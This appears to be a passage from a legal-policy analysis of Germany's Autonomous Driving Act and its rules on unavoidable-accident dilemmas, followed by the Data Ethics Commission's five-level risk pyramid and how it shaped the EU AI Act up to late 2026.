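The decree forbids ranking the children below the passenger, so in the hillside case a manufacturer could not program the car to always save its passenger at the children's expense. But it does not require the car to drive over the cliff either, because it does not specify what to do when the children and the passenger rank equally.

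This protection covers everyone outside the car, including other motorists who create traffic risks themselves, which makes it broader than the last sentence of rule 9. It is also narrower, because it applies only to conflicts with the occupants. It does not settle a case with three people in front of the car and one on the pavement, since all four are outside. The decree requires a car to swerve only when this endangers nobody else, so a car that brakes in its lane has not broken that duty. However, there is no explicit ban on steering towards the person on the pavement.

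Neither the Act nor the decree explicitly prohibits offsetting lives or requires cars to save the larger group. Article 1 of the Basic Law still applies, and most German legal scholars read it as a ban on offsetting lives. A manufacturer that programmed a car to sacrifice one person to save three could not safely rely on the Act's lack of a prohibition.

### Institutions and data

The action plan had promised to prepare for a public institution that would accompany the work on dilemmas, but the Act did not create one. Keepers must give accident data to the Federal Motor Transport Authority when it needs the data for monitoring, and the authority may share anonymised data with universities and other research bodies. Researchers could learn a good deal from this. But the authority also investigates whether the vehicles it approved are safe, and an independent agency would find it easier to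 conclude that an approval was a mistake.

The commission wanted a neutral body to compile a scenario catalogue from different sources and derive common tests from it. Under the decree, each manufacturer instead submits its own catalogue with its application. The authority can ask for more information and bring in outside experts, so manufacturers do not simply certify themselves. But they choose the initial scenarios, and a rare situation that one company has discovered need not appear in another company's tests.

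Under the bill, vehicle keepers must store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed and commands sent to the car. They must do so when events such as accidents, near misses, unplanned swerves and interventions by the supervisor occur. Authorities must delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it, and no later than three years after the vehicle stops operating. Manufacturers must explain the privacy settings in plain language and let the keeper adjust them.

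Rule 15 had given the decision to keepers or users "in principle", which allows exceptions, and accident investigation is a reasonable one. The change in who decides is bigger. A shuttle's keeper is the transport operator, so the settings give passengers no control over records of their journeys.

The experts whom the Bundestag's transport committee heard on 3 May 2021 also discussed privacy. In *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2021), the lawyer Hessel cited the commission in support of privacy-friendly factory settings and warned against making private vehicle keepers responsible for data protection, because they usually cannot control how the car processes data.

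Hessel was less convinced by the commission's ethics. Hessel objected that the members had put protecting people above utility, yet justified automation by its usefulness in reducing harm. These positions are largely compatible, since reducing harm is a way of protecting people. Hessel's stronger objection was to the tension within rule 9 between the ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries. The bill did not resolve this tension because it contained no rule on numbers.

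### What the critics say

Kriebitz and colleagues found the Act less detailed than the commission's rules, which one of them, Lütge, had helped write as a commission member. They objected that the Act does not define personal characteristics, leaving it unclear whether a car that must hit either a jaywalker or someone crossing lawfully may take that difference into account. They also wanted a clear rule on the number of potential victims, and argued that the state should set it because companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide such questions.

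The memorandum partly addresses the point about definitions, because courts can use it to interpret the Act and its examples match those in rule 9. Courts would still have to decide how to treat the jaywalker, since breaking a traffic rule is conduct rather than a feature like age. Kriebitz and colleagues thought such cases were not yet urgent because the Act allows only limited uses in limited areas. They described the Act as a proof of concept that lawmakers would later have to revise for private cars.

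Like the commission's rules, the Act gives programmers no concrete answer. Kirchmair therefore doubts that it can serve as a model for other countries, especially those whose constitutions do not protect human dignity the way Germany's does.

Kirchmair uses the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre to show that European human rights law may allow more than German law does. Russian forces used gas against the hostage-takers, which also affected the hostages. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of gas because the hostages had a real chance of survival. Decisions programmed into crash software also often involve chances of survival. But Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the people it endangered, whereas a car that swerves towards a bystander does not help that person.

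The government would presumably reply, as in its memorandum, that no law can cover every dilemma. This is a good argument against a catalogue of cases but a weak one against a rule on numbers, which would be just as general as the ban on using personal characteristics. The government could better defend leaving out such a rule on constitutional grounds, because an order to sacrifice the smaller group would have invited a challenge based on the 2006 judgment about hijacked aircraft. A complete ban on considering numbers would have decided a question on which the commission wanted more research.

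Manufacturers are also not entirely free, because the Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand access to their software and algorithms. It could then discover how a car is programmed to choose between larger and smaller groups of people, but the Act gives it no specific standard for judging that choice.

### European rules and developments up to 2026

The government presented the Act as an interim solution until the European Union had its own rules. The EU rules followed soon afterwards in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 of 5 August 2022, which sets requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. As Kirchmair quotes it, the regulation contains two of the German accident clauses. The system may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put the protection of the vehicle's occupants above that of people outside it.

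Germany had submitted a draft of its decree to the European Commission in 2021, so officials in Brussels could have drawn on it. The similar wording makes it plausible that they did but does not prove it. The regulation also states that accident-avoidance strategies should consider how vulnerable the road users involved are. This provision is closer to the driving commission's rule 5 than anything in the German accident clauses is.

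The European text is no clearer on whether the number of people at risk should matter. It requires the system to "minimise risks" to occupants and other road users. A manufacturer could read this as an instruction to steer towards the smaller group, or as a general duty to drive and brake safely. The UN's framework for automated vehicles, which Kriebitz and colleagues quote, prohibits any "non-tolerable risk". That principle sets a general level of safety but does not specify whom to protect when someone will be hurt either way.

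Early use of Level 4 in Germany was modest. In November 2022 the Federal Motor Transport Authority approved a driverless parking system from Mercedes-Benz and Bosch for a garage at Stuttgart airport. A car can nearly always stop at parking speed, so the system hardly tests the accident clauses.

Lawmakers amended the decree in July 2023 and again in May 2026, but they kept the transport ministry's rule on people outside the car and added no instruction about the number of victims to the section on accidents. The bill had also provided for the ministry to evaluate the Act after the end of 2023 and, if necessary, again by 2030. It listed the development of autonomous driving, compatibility with data protection law, and the results of test permits as particular subjects for evaluation, but not the accident clauses.

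## The Data Ethics Commission's five levels of risk and their path into European law

In October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission proposed sorting software by the harm it could do and regulating it accordingly. Its Opinion is 240 pages long, according to the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, and ranges from everyday software to autonomous weapons. Less than five years later, the European Union adopted the AI Act, which has a similar structure.

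### Principles, data and algorithms

The Opinion starts from seven principles: human dignity, self-determination, privacy, security, democracy, justice and solidarity, and sustainability. The commission held that digital technology had not changed the values in the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but that lawmakers had to balance them anew. Recommendations 1 to 35 concern data and the rights of people who help to generate them, and recommendations 36 to 75 concern algorithmic systems. The commission separated the two because a system can harm people without processing any personal data.

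Hansen (2021) recalled in *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* that some data protection officials had doubted beforehand whether an approach based on ethics was a good idea. The commission responded that ethical principles cannot replace regulation, especially where fundamental rights are at stake and the elected legislature has to make the central decisions. It also warned that laws covering every detail could hold back innovation, and wanted technical standards and self-regulation to supplement legislation.

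None of the 75 recommendations in the Data Ethics Commission's executive summary refers to the driving commission, even where the two commissions' subjects overlap. The Data Ethics Commission used the example of a bank's credit checks to explain who should be liable for autonomous technology. It mentioned mobility only as one of the sectors where the demand for access to data needed study.

The data recommendations had mixed results. In recommendation 5, the commission rejected data ownership and argued that people and companies who help generate data should instead have specific rights, such as access or correction. Wendehorst (2024), who had co-chaired the commission, wrote in *Datenethikkommission revisited* that the EU had adopted this concept. The EU's Data Act of 2023, for example, lets users of connected devices obtain the data their devices produce. Recommendation 8 called for new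 duties for online services and national rules on the data of the dead, because heirs can now receive almost complete records of someone's private conversations. Wendehorst still listed this problem as unsolved in January 2024.

### How the commission measured risk

The commission calls an algorithmic system's potential for harm its "system criticality" and judges it by how likely and how severe the harm would be. Severity depends on the rights affected, the harm to each person, the number of people harmed and the damage to society as a whole, which can exceed the sum of the individual harms. Likelihood depends partly on the complexity of the decision and the system's role in it. It can also matter whether the state or a company runs the system, and how much market power the company has.

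The commission distinguished three roles for algorithms in decisions. A decision on a benefit claim, for example, is algorithm-based if an official considers a calculated score along with other information. It is algorithm-driven if the score leaves the official little real choice, and algorithm-determined if the system sends out the refusal by itself. European data protection law has special rules for fully automated decisions. The commission wanted additional protection for the other two kinds because software can influence them almost as much.

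The criticality pyramid has five levels, and the measures accumulate from level 2 to level 4.

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures the commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Labelling, a published risk assessment, disclosure to authorities, checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Also approval in advance |
| 4 | Serious | Also continuous supervision through a live interface, and publication of the main factors and their weights |
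| 5 | Untenable | Full or partial ban |

Not every measure is compulsory at its level. Approval in advance "may be justified" at level 3, for instance, and authorities may require a live connection to the running system at level 4. The commission left lawmakers to decide how to weigh the factors against each other and where to draw the line between levels, as part of a single assessment scheme for all sectors. Until they did, two authorities could apply the same criteria to the same system and assign it different levels.

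### A drinks machine and a driverless shuttle

Hansen's slides place a drinks machine at level 1, along with controlled spam filters. The table compares such a machine with a driverless shuttle bus. The machine's level is Hansen's, but the rest of the comparison is an illustration that does not come from the commission.

| Illustrative application | Drinks machine | Driverless shuttle |
|---|---|---|
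| Possible harm | A customer loses the price of a drink | Passengers or pedestrians are hurt or die |
| Reversible? | Yes, by a refund | Often not |
| People affected | One at a time | Several at once; a software fault could affect a whole fleet |
| Human decision in each case? | No | No, in ordinary driving |
| Likelihood of serious harm | Practically zero | Low on a slow, approved route |
| Probable level | 1 | 3, or 4 for a large fleet |

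Both systems act without a human deciding each case, yet they are at least two levels apart, so automation alone does not make a system critical.

A system's level can also depend on how it is used. If the operator of the drinks machine adds an app that sets each customer's price based on earlier purchases, some customers could pay more than others without knowing why. Hansen gave dynamic pricing as an example for levels 2 to 4 and mentioned personalisation and market power as relevant factors. Level 2 seems right here because the sums are small, but the system might reach level 3 if one company ran nearly all the machines in a region.

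Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, objected in its *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten und den Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020) that the commission saw potential for harm even in a drinks machine's algorithm. It thought the commission treated algorithms as generally risky, although the commission had said that the risk depends on where and how people use them. Bitkom feared overregulation and bureaucracy that would help nobody and could undermine the government's strategy of promoting AI.

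Bitkom's objection fails for the ordinary drinks machine, because level 1 includes systems with no potential for harm, and the commission wanted these to meet only the general quality requirements that apply to any product. The objection is stronger at the boundary with level 2. Any system with "some" potential for harm could fall into level 2, and its operator would have to label it and publish a risk assessment. The commission had not drawn this boundary precisely, so the cost to business would depend on how strictly lawmakers drew it.

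For the shuttle, the pyramid leads to much the same result as the driving commission's demand for official licensing. But the driving commission wanted every automated vehicle to be publicly licensed, whereas the Data Ethics Commission considered approval useful only at levels 3 and 4. The driving commission also made approval conditional on a positive balance of risks compared with human drivers, a comparison that criticality does not include. A shuttle that halved the number of accidents would still be at level 3 or 4, because people could still die. This is reasonable as long as the level decides only how closely an authority examines the shuttle. The authority would need something like the driving commission's condition to decide whether to approve it.

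### From recommendation 43 to the AI Act

In recommendation 43, the commission proposed an EU regulation on algorithmic systems with general requirements for all sectors. More specific European and national laws would build on it. The day after publication, Fortune (2019) predicted that the German ideas would spread to the rest of Europe, as German data protection rules had.

In February 2020 the European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* cited the five-level scheme, along with a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification system, as a sign that member states were taking separate approaches. The European Commission warned that the single market could fragment without common rules. The German proposal therefore helped it argue for a European law, but at this stage it did not adopt the five levels. It was considering binding requirements only for high-risk AI. Providers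 of other systems could have met the requirements voluntarily and received a quality label, as the law firm Härting explained.

In its reply to the White Paper, the German government asked for more than two levels of risk and doubted that existing law was enough for everything below high risk. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had more levels. It banned some practices, set strict requirements for high-risk systems, required disclosure for others such as chatbots and deepfakes, and left most AI without new duties.

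Wendehorst (2021), in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, found many of the German commission's points in the proposal, but warned that a similar pyramid in similar colours hid "very important differences". Three years later Wendehorst went further, saying that EU lawmakers had drawn on the German pyramid and its risk-based approach. Wendehorst co-chaired the German commission and so knows the subject well, but is also judging the success of its work. The slides offer no evidence from the people who drafted the law.

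The documents show that the European Commission cited the five-level scheme as a reason for legislating. The scheme plausibly also contributed to the additional levels in the proposal, since the German government had asked for them and one of the Data Ethics Commission's 16 members worked for the European Commission. But EU law had already graded medical devices by risk, and the AI Act's conformity assessments and CE marks come from European product safety law, not from the German scheme.

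Other recommendations reached European law separately. The commission had expected changes to the EU's product liability rules, which dated from the 1980s, and a new directive in 2024 explicitly extended them to software. Lawmakers did less about recommendation 74, which would make companies liable for autonomous technology as they are for human assistants. A bank, for example, would be at least as liable for its credit-checking software as for an employee doing the same work. One question Wendehorst considered still unsolved was when an AI system's actions are legally attributable to its user.

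### What changed on the way

The table compares the German proposal with the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| | Data Ethics Commission | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Five | Usually described as four, plus separate rules for general-purpose models |
| How a system gets its level | Assessment of likelihood and severity | Mainly lists of practices, uses and products |
| Scope | All algorithmic systems | AI systems that infer how to produce their outputs; no military uses |
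| Checks before launch | Approval or preliminary checks by authorities may apply from level 3 | Providers usually assess their own high-risk systems; outside bodies check some biometric systems and certain products |
| Checks during use | Live interface possible at level 4 | Providers monitor their systems; authorities can demand documents and logs |
| Risk assessment | Published from level 2 | Only some users of high-risk AI must assess effects on fundamental rights; no general duty to publish in full |
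| Supervision | Sectoral authorities with help from a national centre | National authorities; the European Commission for general-purpose models |

The lists make the AI Act more predictable, because companies can usually look up whether a use counts as high-risk instead of estimating society-wide harm. But the strict requirements do not apply to harmful uses that lawmakers did not list, such as the drinks machine's personalised pricing. Hansen's example for level 5, the top of the pyramid, was autonomous weapons, which the AI Act does not cover.

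The consumer federation vzbv, which had a seat on the Data Ethics Commission, criticised the 2021 proposal for similar reasons. In its *Evaluierung* (2021), vzbv objected that the list of bans was too short and that the high-risk category largely ignored financial harm. Its example was software that insurers use as a lie detector. It also criticised the lack of independent checks and of a duty to publish risk assessments. vzbv partly blamed pressure from business and argued that stricter rules would make people trust the technology more.

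Parliament and the member states corrected some of this before they adopted the Act. The final high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The ban on manipulation is no longer limited to physical and psychological harm, and the ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as authorities. Wendehorst had questioned these limits on the bans in 2021 and noted that the proposal gave affected people no individual rights. Under Article 86 of the final Act, people can demand an explanation of many decisions that rest on high-risk AI and significantly affect them. This is close to the commission's recommendation 47, which called for individual explanations in certain cases.

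The method of checking changed much less. Providers of recruitment software, for instance, can still assess their own products before selling them, although the Act classifies such software as high-risk. Self-assessment is quicker and cheaper than official approval, and providers know their systems best. But they also have an interest in a favourable result, and authorities may discover mistakes only after the software has rejected many applicants. The German commission had wanted advance approval to prevent such harm.

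### Why the AI Act says little about driverless cars

Under Article 2(2), most of the AI Act does not apply directly to safety-related AI in motor vehicles. A shuttle's driving software can count as high-risk, but its manufacturer does not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts new technical rules under vehicle approval law. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and security against attacks, but not whom a car should protect in an unavoidable accident.

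The driverless shuttle therefore remains subject to the EU's vehicle approval rules and, in Germany, to the Autonomous Driving Act. Other software on board can still fall under the AI Act. If the shuttle has an AI voice assistant, for example, passengers must be able to tell they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The Data Ethics Commission had recommended the same kind of labelling wherever people might confuse humans and machines.

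Under this division, an authority must approve a driverless shuttle before it carries passengers, as both German commissions would have wanted, but recruitment software needs no such approval, although it too can do significant harm. The difference comes from the older laws for each sector. European countries licensed vehicles long before anyone proposed a law on AI, but had no comparable approval system for software that ranks job applicants.

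### The position in late 2026

The AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027. The EU then postponed both through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the first group now applies from 2 December 2027 and the second from 2 August 2028. The rules closest to the German commission's levels 3 and 4 will therefore take effect more than eight years after it recommended them.

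The same amendment banned apps that use AI to undress people in pictures, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that the ban had taken effect. The EU had to amend the Act because it bans only the practices it lists. The German commission's level 5 covered any system with an untenable potential for harm, so lawmakers could have used its criteria to identify such apps. Punishing anyone would still have required a clear legal prohibition.

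Germany also has to decide who enforces the Act. In recommendation 56, the Data Ethics Commission called for a national centre of competence to help specialised authorities examine algorithmic systems. In 2021, vzbv knew of no government plan for one and hoped that the future AI supervisor would take on the role. EU countries had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but Germany missed the deadline. In September 2025 the federal digital ministry presented a draft implementing law that would make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, the main supervisor. The draft also provided for a coordination and competence centre at the agency to support other authorities. This would be close to what the commission recommended, but limited to AI systems under the Act.
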